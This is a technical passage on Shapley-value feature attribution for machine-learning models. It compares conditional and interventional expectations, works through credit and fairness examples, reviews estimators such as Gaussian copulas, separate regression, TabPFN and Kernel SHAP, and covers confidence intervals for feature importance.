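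One example from Aas and colleagues is a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 summaries of customers' bank balances and transactions over a year, including the minimum and maximum balance of the same account. Drawing these features independently can pair one customer's minimum with another's much lower maximum, a combination no account could have. Aas and colleagues argue that an explanation should evaluate the model at appropriate combinations of features.

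They compared attributions from the two versions for two customers and found considerable differences. For one customer, the attribution to a measure of how much the credit account's balance varied was positive in one version and negative in the other. Real data have no known correct attributions, so they supported their version by showing that its draws lay closer to real customers. This shows that the inputs were more realistic, but the argument for preferring the resulting attributions assumes that realistic inputs are the right ones to use. Their simulations cannot settle that either, because they measured error against exact conditional attributions, just as Janzing and colleagues measured it against interventional ones.

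In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue that interventional attributions are not even a controlled test of how a model's formula uses its inputs, because the hybrids fall off the data manifold, where the model had no training data. The data manifold is the set of feature combinations that can occur, which is often much smaller than the set one could type into the model. If tax is a fixed function of pay, for instance, all real people lie on a curve in the plane of pay and tax.

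Frye and colleagues compared the interventional and conditional versions on a task with a known answer. They generated 10,000 points, each with 20 features that were noisy readings of one hidden number, either 0 or 1. In 1 per cent of the points, the first five features were readings of the opposite number. An isolation forest, a set of trees that flags unusual points, identified these outliers perfectly. Frye and colleagues counted an explanation of an outlier as correct if the first five features received the five largest attributions. The interventional version was wrong for a quarter of the outliers at low noise and two thirds at the highest noise. The conditional version was wrong far less often.

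The hybrids caused the errors. Suppose the first five features are absent and the other 15 are readings of 1. Half the time, the borrowed values come from a point whose hidden number is 0, so the hybrid is already an outlier before the five responsible features join the coalition. Their marginal contributions shrink, and other features can rank above them.

This experiment is good evidence for using conditional expectations in outlier detection, where a point is flagged because some of its values don't fit with the others. But the task suits conditional expectations because the correct answer is a fact about correlations in the data. The experiment doesn't show that they would also be better for a rejected borrower who wants to know which inputs lowered a score.

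Frye and colleagues also show that when a model is as good as possible, conditional attributions measure how informative each feature is about the outcome and no longer reflect peculiarities of the model. For such a model, f(x) equals the true probability of the outcome given all the features, so the expected value of f(x) given the features in S equals the true probability given S. This explains why retraining on education alone gave 1.6 in the earlier example, the same value as the conditional expectation.

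Frye and colleagues checked the result using a random forest that predicted whether people had used LSD from whether they had used ten other drugs. They trained another forest for each of the 1,024 possible coalitions and divided the accuracy among the features. These shares agreed with the original forest's conditional attributions, averaged over the data. The agreement depends on having a good model, because conditional attributions describe the model's predictions, and a poor model may rely on a feature that has little to do with the outcome.

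### Two models that always agree

Suppose a lender's records contain each applicant's standardised pay twice, once from the application form (x₁) and once from the employer (x₂), and the two figures are always equal. The models f = x₁ and g = x₂ then give every applicant the same score. For an applicant with standardised pay of 1, the attributions are as follows.

| | f = x₁ | g = x₂ |
|---|---|---|
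| Conditional | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Interventional | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |

As with the identical binary features earlier, the conditional expectation splits the credit because either column reveals the other, whatever the model's formula. Frye and colleagues generalise this to any expression that equals zero on all the data, as x₂ − x₁ does here. Adding such an expression to one of a model's inputs changes no prediction on real data. Adding x₂ − x₁ to the input of f gives x₁ + (x₂ − x₁) = x₂, which turns f into g. Conditional attributions are the same for all models related in this way, because the attributions depend on a model's outputs only where there are data.

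If an explanation is supposed to describe how a model has treated people, the conditional version is better here, since f has treated everyone the same way g has. But an engineer also needs to know what would happen if the employers' feed failed and filled the second column with zeros. The scores from f would not change, while those from g would all become 0, and only the interventional attributions show this difference.

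### Credit for features the model never uses

The same property gives education its 0.8 points. In their 2022 survey, Chen and colleagues show that an unused feature can receive as much credit as the feature it is correlated with, and acknowledge that this can feel unnatural. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that a company might remove a feature from its model for fairness, then see a sizeable attribution to it and wrongly conclude that the model still responds to it.

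In a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of ten features, they found nonzero attributions for unused features. Some of that credit may have come from the small size of the dataset, 442 patients. If no other patient has exactly the same blood measurement, filtering on it leaves only the patient whose prediction is being explained, so even an irrelevant measurement appears to reveal the prediction.

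Rozenfeld's deeper objection is that the method assumes causation in both directions on the basis of a correlation. In the running example, learning education first gives education 1.6 points and income 0.4, which is how a causal analysis would divide the credit if education affected income. Learning income first gives education 0 and income 2, as a causal analysis would if income affected education. The conditional attributions, 0.8 for education and 1.2 for income, are the averages of these two results. Rozenfeld concludes that the method should be avoided.

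The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion is too strong. The conditional expectation is only a guess, like guessing a stranger's income from her education, and it requires no view about which causes which. The objection applies to readers who take the 0.8 as the effect of education on the score.

Others welcome credit for unused features because it can expose a proxy, a permitted feature that stands in for a forbidden one. Kumar and colleagues give the example of redlining, in which lenders refuse loans to certain neighbourhoods and can thereby discriminate by race without recording it. They cite Adler and colleagues, who treat a feature as having indirect influence if the other features can predict it. If a model used only the neighbourhood, an interventional attribution to race would be 0.

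Frye and colleagues used census data to demonstrate the problem. They trained a neural network to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The altered network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5 per cent of people, but the interventional attribution to sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero. The conditional attributions remained similar to those of the original network. An auditor relying on the interventional figure could have believed that the retraining had removed the sex bias, even though almost nobody's prediction had changed.

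Conditional credit for sex is still weak evidence of discrimination. If men in the data earn more, sex will get some credit even when the model uses only income. That credit is the same whether the lender chose income because it predicts repayment or because it tracks sex, so an auditor needs other evidence to distinguish the two cases. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen and colleagues suggest using conditional attributions to find such dependence. Their example is a mortality model that excluded body mass index, but they note that an ordinary correlation analysis can also identify surrogates.

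A feature can also receive credit without being needed. *MinShap* (2026) considers a chain in which X₁ affects X₂, X₂ affects X₃, and X₃ affects the outcome. Once X₃ is known, X₁ adds no information about the outcome. Its Shapley value based on predictive power is still positive, because in some orders X₁ is added before the other two features. Someone using these values to choose which columns to collect could keep a redundant one.

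As one remedy, *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* separates the part of a conditional attribution that comes from a feature's dependence on other features from the part that comes from the model's use of the feature. In the running example, all of education's 0.8 points come from what it reveals about income. Income's 1.2 points come from the model's use of income, since education's value has no effect on the output. With this breakdown, a reader could see that the model did not use education, even though education was informative about income.

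### Listing the same information twice

If unused features can receive credit, the analyst has to decide which of them to include. Kumar and colleagues examine the simplest case, in which the model uses only features A and B and the analyst also includes C, an exact copy of B. Under the conditional expectation, the coalitions {B}, {C} and {B, C} all have the same value because they provide the same information.

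With only A and B in the game, A comes first in half of the orders, so its attribution is

φ(A) = ½[v(A) − v(∅)] + ½[v(A, B) − v(B)].

With C added, A comes first in only a third of the orders. In the other two thirds, B or C has already arrived, and it makes no difference which. The attribution becomes

φ(A) = ⅓[v(A) − v(∅)] + ⅔[v(A, B) − v(B)].

The change matters whenever A adds a different amount before B than after it, as it does when the features interact. Suppose A is savings and B is income, both standardised and independent, and the model is savings + income + 2 × savings × income. An applicant with both equal to 1 has a prediction of 4, against an average of 0. Either feature adds 1 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second.

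| | Income listed once | Income listed twice |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | 2 | 2.33 |
| Income | 2 | 0.83 |
| Copy of income | | 0.83 |
| Total | 4 | 4 |

The copy hasn't changed any predictions, but savings and income appeared equally important before, and now savings appear almost three times as important as either income column. The two income columns together receive 1.67 points, less than the 2 that income received alone. With the interventional expectation, adding a copy that the model ignores would leave savings and income at 2 each.

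If the original features are correlated, duplicating one can change another's attribution even without an interaction. In the running example, income adds 2 points when it enters before education and 0.4 when it enters after. Listing education twice reduces income's attribution from 1.2 to ⅓ × 2 + ⅔ × 0.4 = 0.93, and the two unused education columns receive 1.07 between them. With nine copies of education, income would receive only 0.56. An analyst could move most of the credit away from the only feature the model uses by adding columns to the explanation.

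Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same function could reach different figures because only one included a copy of a sensitive feature. Combining copies into one player restores the original result. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* mentions proposals to group dependent features in this way, or to divide credit among the groups first and then within each group. Grouping is easy to justify for exact copies, but if education and income have a correlation of 0.8, the analyst must decide whether they are one piece of information or two, and the attributions depend on that decision.

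### The dispute over linearity

Sundararajan and Najmi's claim that conditional attributions violate linearity also depends on which features are listed for each model. Their example listed one feature for each of the models y² and x, but both features for their sum. The example used these data.

| Frequency | x | y | y² | x + y² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost never | 5 | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| About half | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
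| About half | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The input to explain is (5, 5). Knowing that x = 5 identifies the top row as surely as knowing that y = 5, so including x as a feature when explaining the model y² halves y's attribution from 22.5 to 11.25.

Linearity always holds when the models share the same list of features, because the average of a sum over any group of people is the sum of the averages. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025), which mainly uses conditional expectations, states linearity in this form.

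Sundararajan and Najmi also report large failures of linearity for an ensemble of two trees trained on the diabetes data. Each tree had depth two, so it could use at most three of the ten features. Explaining each tree with only its own features would produce the same mismatch.

The example still shows that conditional expectations are harder to compute. With the interventional expectation, features that a tree never uses are dummy players in its game, so software can explain each tree using only the handful of features it uses and add up the results. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* notes that this shortcut is not valid for the conditional game, in which explaining each tree requires all the features.

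## Estimating conditional expectations from data

A lender that wants conditional attributions usually has a table of past applicants and no formula for the joint distribution of their features. It has to estimate v(S) for every coalition except the empty and full ones, whose values are already known. With d features, there are 2^d − 2 coalitions to estimate, or 254 for eight features and 16,382 for fourteen. Each estimate requires the average prediction among people who match the applicant being explained on the features in S, and the table may contain few such people or none.

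### When nobody matches

Filtering worked for the hundred imaginary people because education and income each took only two values, but the values of continuous features rarely repeat exactly. Suppose the woman in the running example is in the table, and nobody else shares her exact education or income. Filtering on either feature leaves only her row, so v(education) and v(income) both equal her prediction of 2. Whichever feature is added first gets the whole gap, so each ends up with 1 point instead of the correct 0.8 and 1.2.

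Sundararajan and Najmi show that the same thing happens with any number of features. If every value in the explained input is unique in the data, each of the d features comes first in 1/d of the orders and is assigned the full gap in those orders. All the features therefore get equal credit, regardless of how the model uses them.

Their study of 442 diabetes patients illustrates the problem. The model was a Lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero. It kept body mass index, blood pressure and one blood serum measurement, with coefficients of 399, 4.9 and 291. Correlation could justify some of the credit that filtering gave to the seven unused features. But Sundararajan and Najmi point out that adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would make the attributions to all ten features identical. Noise that small would hardly change how the features are related.

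They also tried accepting patients whose values were within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of the explained patient's on each feature. The attributions changed with the width of the window, and they found no clear way to choose it. A narrow window also leaves few matching people as the number of features grows. Among 10,000 people with independent standardised features, about 480 are within 0.1 of 1 on one feature, 23 on two and one on three.

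### Drawing the absent values from a fitted distribution

One way round the shortage is to fit a distribution to the whole table and draw the absent features from it. Aas and colleagues propose several versions. The simplest assumes that all the features are jointly Gaussian, which leaves only their means and covariance matrix to estimate. For each coalition, the conditional distribution of the absent features is then also Gaussian, with the mean given earlier and covariance matrix

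Σ_S̄S̄ − Σ_S̄S Σ_SS⁻¹ Σ_SS̄.

The software draws values from this distribution, combines them with the present features, runs the model and averages the outputs. To value education alone for the woman, it draws incomes with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.6. The resulting predictions have mean 1.6 and standard deviation 1.2, so an average of 250 draws is typically off by about 0.08. More draws reduce this error, but they can't correct a wrong assumption about the distribution. For instance, if incomes cluster around two separate levels with none in between, a Gaussian will often produce incomes in the gap.

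A Gaussian copula keeps each feature's own distribution and assumes a Gaussian form only for the dependence between features. The software converts every value to a Gaussian score according to its rank, draws the absent scores given the present ones, and converts the results back. If the woman's education is at the 84th percentile, its score is 1. If the software draws 0.8 for her income score, which corresponds to the 79th percentile, it gives her the income at that percentile in the data, however skewed incomes are. As Olsen and colleagues explain, a Gaussian copula treats high and low values symmetrically and makes joint extremes rare, so it would fit poorly if two features were only loosely related in ordinary times but fell sharply together in a crisis. More flexible copulas exist. Neither the Gaussian nor the copula version handles categories such as occupation unless the analyst first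 turns them into numbers.

Aas and colleagues also propose a method that uses real records and gives more weight to those that resemble the applicant. The distance between the applicant x and record i, using only the present features, is

Dᵢ = √[(x_S − xⁱ_S)ᵀ Σ_SS⁻¹ (x_S − xⁱ_S)/|S|],

which adjusts for the features' variances and correlations. The record's weight is wᵢ = exp(−Dᵢ²/2σ²), and the estimate of the coalition's value is

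v(S) ≈ Σ wᵢ f(x_S, xⁱ_S̄)/Σ wᵢ.

The method keeps only the most heavily weighted records, for example those that make up 90 per cent of the total weight. It still overwrites their present features with the applicant's, but because these records are already similar to the applicant's, the hybrids are less likely to be unrealistic.

The bandwidth σ determines how similar a record must be to get much weight. With σ = 0.1, a person whose education is 1.1 has a weight of 0.61 in the woman's calculation, and one whose education is 1.3 has a weight of 0.01. A small bandwidth makes the estimate noisy because few records have much weight, while a large one gives more weight to people who are unlike her. With unlimited data, the estimate of v(education) in the running example would be 1.6/(1 + σ²).

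| Bandwidth σ | Estimated v(education) | Attribution to education |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

As σ grows, the weights approach equality and the estimate approaches the interventional expectation. The choice of σ can therefore move the attributions most of the way from conditional to interventional values. Aas and colleagues choose σ with a statistical criterion that balances fit against complexity, or fix it at 0.1.

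In simulations with three features, the Gaussian version was best for Gaussian features, and distance weighting was best when the features formed two separate clusters. Distance weighting worked well for coalitions of up to about three features, but the Gaussian and copula versions did better for larger ones. Aas and colleagues therefore suggest using distance weighting for small coalitions and a fitted distribution for the rest.

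### Trees and autoencoders

Two other methods learn the conditional distributions without assuming a particular shape, and both accept categorical and numerical features. The first fits a conditional inference tree, which repeatedly splits the records on the present features, using significance tests to find splits that are informative about the absent ones. To value a coalition, the software follows the applicant's present values down to a leaf and draws the absent values from the training records there. If the present features carry no detectable information about the absent ones, the tree has no splits and the software draws from the whole table, as the interventional expectation does. Each coalition needs its own tree, and Olsen and colleagues judged the method infeasible for census data with 14 features.

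The second method trains one neural network, a variational autoencoder, for all the coalitions. During training, the software hides some features of each record and the network learns to generate plausible values for them from the rest. It can then sample the absent features for any coalition. This avoids fitting thousands of trees, but training can be slow, and the number of passes needed through the data varies widely. Olsen and colleagues used 200 for the census data and 40,000 for a smaller dataset on shellfish.

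### Predicting the output directly

Estimating the whole distribution of the absent features is an indirect way to find a coalition's value, which is a single number. The conditional expectation is the best guess of the model's output under squared error, so one can train a regression to estimate it directly. The regression uses each person's present features as inputs and the original model's output for that person as the target. The retraining method described earlier instead fits models to the real outcomes.

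Separate regression trains a new model for each coalition. Any kind of regression works if it is flexible enough to fit the conditional expectation. For example, if the original model were income squared, a straight line would fail because the expected output given education would be a curve.

Surrogate regression trains one model for all the coalitions. Its inputs are the feature values, with absent ones set to 0, and an indicator for each feature that equals 1 when the feature is absent. The row for the woman's education alone would be (1, 0, 0, 1), where the first 0 replaces her income and the final 1 marks it as absent. Without the indicators, the surrogate could not distinguish an absent income from an income of 0.

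Training data that include every record under every coalition grow rapidly with the number of features. One thousand records produce 254,000 rows with eight features and more than 65 million with 16. The census data would have needed 491 million rows, and the software ran out of memory. Neural networks can avoid this by hiding a random set of features each time they process a record.

### Which estimator works best

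Olsen and colleagues compared all these approaches. In their main simulations, they trained each model on 1,000 records with eight Gaussian features and explained its predictions for another 250. The correlation between neighbouring features was 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9, and the models ranged from a plain linear regression to sums of curves with interactions. They knew the true conditional distributions, so they could calculate the correct attributions almost exactly and measure each method's mean absolute error.

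On Gaussian data, the methods that assumed a Gaussian distribution or copula were usually the most accurate, as expected. When the features followed the skewed Burr distribution, a method that assumed that distribution was the most accurate, the autoencoder generally came second, and the Gaussian method did worse.

Among the methods that did not assume a distribution, the trees and the autoencoder were generally best at low and moderate correlations. At high correlations, separate regressions matched or outperformed them. The most reliable separate regression was projection pursuit, which adds up curves fitted to weighted sums of the features. Separate linear regression was the most accurate method overall for a linear model with correlated features, but it did poorly for models with interactions. Drawing absent features independently was accurate when the features were independent, but it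 was often the least accurate method when they were highly correlated.

Olsen and colleagues tuned many of the regressions in their comparison but left the distribution-based methods at their default settings, which favoured the regressions.

For real data, they used another score, the average squared difference between the prediction f(x) and the estimated v(S). The score can rank estimators because it is the sum of the estimator's squared distance from the true conditional expectation and a remainder that is the same for every estimator. For example, the errors of 1.44 and 4 calculated earlier for guesses of 1.6 and 0 differ by 2.56, which is the squared distance between the two guesses. Because the remainder is unknown, the score can't show how close the best estimator is to the true conditional expectation.

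Lower scores are better in the table below.

| Data and number of features | Model explained | Independent draws | Gaussian | Autoencoder | Best separate regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, 7 | projection pursuit | 8.679 | 1.349 | 1.182 | 1.169 (projection pursuit) |
| Diabetes, 10 | principal components regression | 0.196 | 0.127 | 0.128 | 0.126 (linear, among others) |
| Red wine, 11 | random forest | 0.145 | 0.118 | 0.093 | 0.071 (random forest) |
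| Census income, 14 | boosted trees | 0.041 | not applicable | 0.027 | 0.026 (boosted trees) |

The last column shows that the best regression had the same form as the model being explained, or a similar one. A random forest's output jumps between levels, and another forest can follow those jumps better than a smooth curve. Independent draws do worst in the abalone data, where the features are measurements of the same shellfish and have an average correlation of 0.89. That result is not evidence against interventional attributions, which are not meant to estimate the conditional expectation.

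Accurate estimates can take a lot of computing time. In one simulation, the Gaussian method took about 9 seconds of processor time per explanation, mostly because it had to run the original model nearly 16 million times for the 250 predictions. Separate projection pursuit took 99 seconds to train and then explained all 250 in under a second. Training took far longer on the census data, where fitting boosted trees, which performed best, for every coalition took 35 days of processor time, and separate random forests took 98 days. A lender that explains every decision might accept long training to get instant explanations, but someone with only a few predictions to explain would do better with a fitted distribution, such as the Gaussian.

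### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained on a huge number of tables so that it can make predictions for a new one without further training. TabPFN, the best known, was trained on more than 100 million artificial datasets. It takes the training records and the new cases as a single input and returns predictions for the new cases. This suits separate regression, where the main computational burden is training thousands of models.

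*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* repeats the comparison by Olsen and colleagues with TabPFN added, using the same data, models and score. In simulations with Gaussian features, TabPFN was the most accurate of the regression methods, but less accurate than the methods that correctly assumed Gaussian data. The results below are for a version of TabPFN with some additional training on real data, and each prediction is the average of eight runs of the network.

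| Data | TabPFN score | TabPFN time | Best earlier score | Time for that method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, 7 features | 1.136 | 2 minutes | 1.169 | 2 minutes |
| Abalone, 8 features | 1.142 | 4 minutes | 1.180 | 12 hours |
| Diabetes | 0.125 | 14 minutes | 0.126 | 2 seconds |
| Red wine | 0.129 | 29 minutes | 0.071 | 9 hours |
| Census income | 0.029 | 3 days | 0.026 | 35 days |

The times are not directly comparable, because TabPFN ran on a GPU and the earlier methods ran on CPUs. Using one run of the network instead of eight cut the census time to about 11 hours with almost no loss of accuracy.

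On the wine data, TabPFN's score is much closer to the 0.145 of independent draws than to the random forest's 0.071. The paper's abstract describes TabPFN as only marginally worse wherever it does not win, which is fair for the census data but not for the wine data. The default version, trained only on artificial data, also scored 0.145, no better than ignoring the dependence between features. An analyst explaining a forest or boosted trees should therefore check TabPFN against a tree-based regression before relying on it.

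TabPFN did less well as a single surrogate for all coalitions. Marking the absent features as missing gave poor results, probably because TabPFN's training tables rarely had whole columns missing. Adding examples with hidden columns to the input helped, but separate regression was still better overall.

### Confidence intervals for importance

All these methods return estimates, and a different sample of applicants would give different ones. Most work on uncertainty concerns global importance, because an average over many people is easier to analyse than one person's attribution. Gnasso uses a version of SAGE, the method that divides predictive performance among the features. His value function is

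V(S) = −E[(f(X) − v(S; X))²],

where v(S; X) is the conditional expectation for a randomly drawn person X. The more accurately the features in S reveal the prediction, the closer V(S) is to zero. The Shapley values of this game add up to the variance of the model's predictions.

In the running example, V is −4 with no features, −1.44 with education alone, and 0 with income alone or with both. Education's importance is therefore ½(4 − 1.44) + ½(0) = 1.28, and income's is ½(4) + ½(1.44) = 2.72.

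To estimate these importances, Gnasso splits the records into three groups and estimates the conditional distributions for each group with a Gaussian copula fitted to the other two. This cross-fitting keeps each record from influencing the distribution used to assess it. For each record, he samples 30 orders of the features and measures how much the squared error falls when the feature of interest is added.

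If v̂ is an average of B random draws, the squared error (f − v̂)² is too large on average by the variance of one draw divided by B, because squaring makes random errors in either direction positive. For education alone, with B = 20, the excess would be 1.44/20 = 0.072. To avoid this, Gnasso divides the draws into two independent batches, with averages v̂ₐ and v̂_b, and uses the product (f − v̂ₐ)(f − v̂_b). Because the batches are independent, their random errors cancel on average, and the product has the correct expectation. The average of this product over all records is the estimated importance, and the spread of the products gives a standard error and a 95 per cent confidence interval.

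Gnasso proves that the intervals reach their nominal coverage in large samples under four assumptions:

- The features have a continuous joint density that stays above some positive level on a bounded region. The Gaussian features in his own simulations do not strictly meet this condition.
- If the prediction function is itself an estimate, its error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of records.
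- The error in the estimated copula shrinks faster than n^(−1/4) too.
- The contributions of individual records to the importance have a finite, positive variance. This excludes features whose importance is exactly zero, although the intervals also worked reasonably well for such features in the simulations.

With 500 records and five independent features, between 91 and 96 per cent of the intervals contained the true importance. This is close to the target, given that each figure comes from 100 simulations and could easily be off by a few points. But conditional and interventional expectations agree when features are independent. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, coverage fell to 73 per cent for one and 68 per cent for the other. In a further test at the same correlation, coverage for the first feature fell from 76 per cent with 500 records to 46 per cent with 2,000. The reported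 standard error halved from 0.29 to 0.15, while the actual spread of the estimates shrank only from 0.51 to 0.46.

Gnasso blames the difficulty of estimating conditional distributions when features are almost copies of each other. The small number of sampled orders may be a simpler explanation. In this design, the first feature explains 8.41 units of variance if it is added before its partner and 0.76 if it is added after, and its true importance is the average, 4.585. An estimate from 30 orders depends heavily on how many of them put it first. If all the records in a group share the same orders, as his notation suggests, this alone would give the estimate a standard deviation of about 0.40, regardless of the number of records. The reported standard error reflects only differences between records, so it would not include this error. Gnasso tested other numbers of orders, but only with independent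 features in a linear model, where the order makes no difference.

His clearest comparison of the two expectations adds an independent third feature to the running example. With a correlation of 0.8, the unused feature was significant in all 60 simulations under the conditional method, but in only 5 per cent under the interventional method. Both results are correct, because the feature's true importance is 1.28 under the conditional definition and 0 under the interventional one. Readers therefore need to know which expectation the analyst chose before they can take a small p-value as evidence that the model uses a feature.

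*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* provides confidence intervals for interventional importance, measured as the average of |φ|^p, the absolute attribution raised to a power p. With p = 2, this would be 4 for income and 0 for education in the running example. Simply squaring and averaging everyone's estimated attributions would pass their errors on to the result. If every estimate is 1 per cent too large, the average square is about 2 per cent too large. The paper adds a correction that cancels the first-order effect of such errors. This makes the intervals valid for large samples even when the attributions come from a flexible regression whose error shrinks fairly slowly as the sample grows. The interventional version requires estimates of regression functions, while Gnasso's requires conditional distributions for every coalition.

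### What the software offers

The best-known package for conditional attributions is shapr, from the Norwegian group behind the Gaussian, copula and distance-weighted estimators. Olsen and colleagues used version 0.2.0, which included those three methods, independent draws and conditional trees, with the autoencoder as an add-on. The package now works in both R and Python. Gnasso describes its range of conditional estimators as broad but notes that it does not provide confidence intervals with established coverage for conditional importance. Neither does xplainfi, a newer R package that computes both conditional and interventional SAGE. Gnasso has released his own method as an R package, shapCopula, but its intervals apply to a feature's importance across a population, not to a single applicant's attribution, such as the 0.8 points for the woman's education.

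## Computing the sum over coalitions, and the two versions for tree models

With either expectation, the Shapley formula requires the values of all 2ⁿ coalitions of n features. The interventional expectation requires one model prediction per background person for each coalition. The table assumes 100 background people and a model that makes 100,000 predictions a second.

| Features | Coalitions | Runs of the model | Time |
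|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 102,400 | 1 second |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 105 million | 17 minutes |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 107 billion | 12 days |

These times are for explaining one prediction. For the mortality model with 79 features, the same computer would need about 19 trillion years. Software therefore either samples the coalitions or exploits the structure of a particular kind of model.

### Sampling orders of arrival

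A feature's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over all orders of arrival. Permutation sampling estimates this by drawing M orders at random and averaging what each feature adds in them. If a feature's marginal contributions have standard deviation s across all orders, the typical error of the estimate is s/√M. In the shop, the amounts paid to Assistant 1 in the six orders have a standard deviation of $6.87. The typical error in estimating the correct $16.67 would therefore be about 69 cents with 100 random orders and about 7 cents with 10,000.

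Štrumbelj and Kononenko's version draws one background person with each order, instead of averaging over all the people for every coalition. It builds two inputs that differ only in the feature of interest, one with the applicant's value and one with the background person's, and records the difference between the model's outputs. In the running example, the difference for income is 2 × (1 − the background person's income). This has mean 2 and standard deviation 2, so 100 draws give income's attribution with a typical error of 0.2. The difference for education is 0 in every draw, so its attribution has no error.

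According to Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, the earliest samplers drew separate samples for each feature. This takes 2n coalition values to get one contribution for every feature. Adding all the features in turn along one order takes only n + 1, but each v(S) still enters at most two contributions, those of the last feature to join S and the next one to be added.

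### Shapley values from a regression

Kernel SHAP uses every sampled coalition to estimate all the attributions at once. It relies on the fact that Shapley values solve a weighted least-squares problem, a connection that Musco and Witter trace to a 1988 paper by Charnes and colleagues. Suppose the owner of the shop must choose three fixed payments that add up to $30, and wants the payments to each smaller crew to match, as closely as possible, what that crew brings in above $50. The Shapley values are the payments φᵢ that minimise

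Σ w(S) × [v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ (over i in S)]²,

where the outer sum covers every coalition except the empty and full ones, and

w(S) = (n − 1)/(C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)).

C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. With three players, every weight is 1/3, so the weights don't affect the answer.

| Crew | Brings in | Shapley payments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 16.67 | −6.67 |
| 2 | 5 | 11.67 | −6.67 |
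| 3 | 0 | 1.67 | −1.67 |
| 1 and 2 | 25 | 28.33 | −3.33 |
| 1 and 3 | 10 | 18.33 | −8.33 |
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 13.33 | −8.33 |

The squares of these gaps add up to 241.67. Moving a dollar from Assistant 1 to Assistant 2 would raise the sum to 245.67, and any other change that kept the total at $30 would raise it too.

With four features, the weights depend on the size of the coalition.

| Features in the coalition | Number of coalitions | Weight of each | Total weight |
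|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/8 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |

Kernel SHAP samples coalitions with probabilities proportional to these weights, calculates their values and fits the regression to the sample. The result would be exact if the sample contained every coalition, correctly weighted.

Good implementations draw each coalition S together with its complement, the features outside S. Every feature then appears in exactly one member of each pair, so none can be over-represented by chance. Pairing also cancels much of the error from interactions. Assistant 1 brings in $10 alone, which is $6.67 less than the correct payment, and adds $25 to the crew of 2 and 3, which is $8.33 more. The average, $17.50, is only 83 cents too high. Assistants 1 and 2 earn an extra $10 as a pair. The first figure leaves this out and the second includes all of it, so the average includes half,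 the $5 that Assistant 1 should get. The remaining 83 cents come from the extra $5 that all three assistants earn together. In a game with no interactions among three or more players, the averages would be exactly right.

### Recent estimators

Musco and Witter's own method, Leverage SHAP, bases the probability of sampling a coalition on its leverage score, a statistical measure of how important one row of data is to a regression. Calculating the scores of all 2ⁿ rows would require the exponential work that sampling is meant to avoid, but Musco and Witter proved that a coalition's score in this regression is 1/C(n, |S|). The software can therefore pick a size with all sizes equally likely, then pick a random coalition of that size. With 30 features, coalitions of one or 29 features make up 26 per cent of the draws in basic Kernel SHAP and 7 per cent in Leverage SHAP.

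They also proved that the number of coalition values needed for a given accuracy grows roughly as n log n. The guaranteed accuracy depends on how closely the coalition values can be matched by adding a fixed amount for each feature present, so the guarantee is weaker for models with strong interactions. No comparable guarantee existed for Kernel SHAP when they submitted their paper, though Tyler Chen and colleagues have since proved one.

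On eight datasets, Musco and Witter measured the squared error of the attributions as a fraction of their squared size. The figures below are averages over 100 runs, each with ten coalition values per feature. The middle column is for the SHAP package's version of Kernel SHAP, which draws coalitions in pairs and avoids repeats.

| Data | Basic Kernel SHAP | Kernel SHAP in the package | Leverage SHAP |
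|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 0.030 | 0.0030 | 0.0002 |
| Census income | 0.060 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| Health survey | 0.054 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Communities | 0.118 | 0.023 | 0.014 |

Leverage SHAP roughly halved the package's squared error on average, which reduces the error in the attributions themselves by about 30 per cent. In most of the datasets, pairing and avoiding repeats made a larger difference than the new probabilities did. In a separate test, pairing alone cut the squared error of Leverage SHAP by a factor of about four or more at every sample size. All the models were boosted trees, chosen because their exact Shapley values are easy to calculate, so the results don't show how the methods compare on neural networks.

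*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) replaces the linear regression with a more flexible model of the coalition values. This can be any model whose Shapley values are easy to compute, such as decision trees. The method calculates those values exactly and uses random sampling only for the part of the game that the fitted model misses. By additivity, the two sets of values sum to the attributions for the original game. The reported error was up to 11 times lower than permutation sampling's, 6.5 times lower than Kernel SHAP's and 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's. These are best cases, and the typical gain may be smaller.

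All these estimators take the value function as given, so drawing more coalitions brings the estimates closer to that function's Shapley values but does not change whether the function is interventional or conditional.

### When an exact answer is feasible

For some models, an algorithm can calculate the exact attributions without going through the coalitions one by one. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard or #P-hard problem, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

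Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, proved that when features are independent, calculating the attributions and calculating the model's average output are equally hard. One direction is immediate, because the attributions add up to f(x) − E[f(X)] and subtracting their sum from f(x) gives the average.

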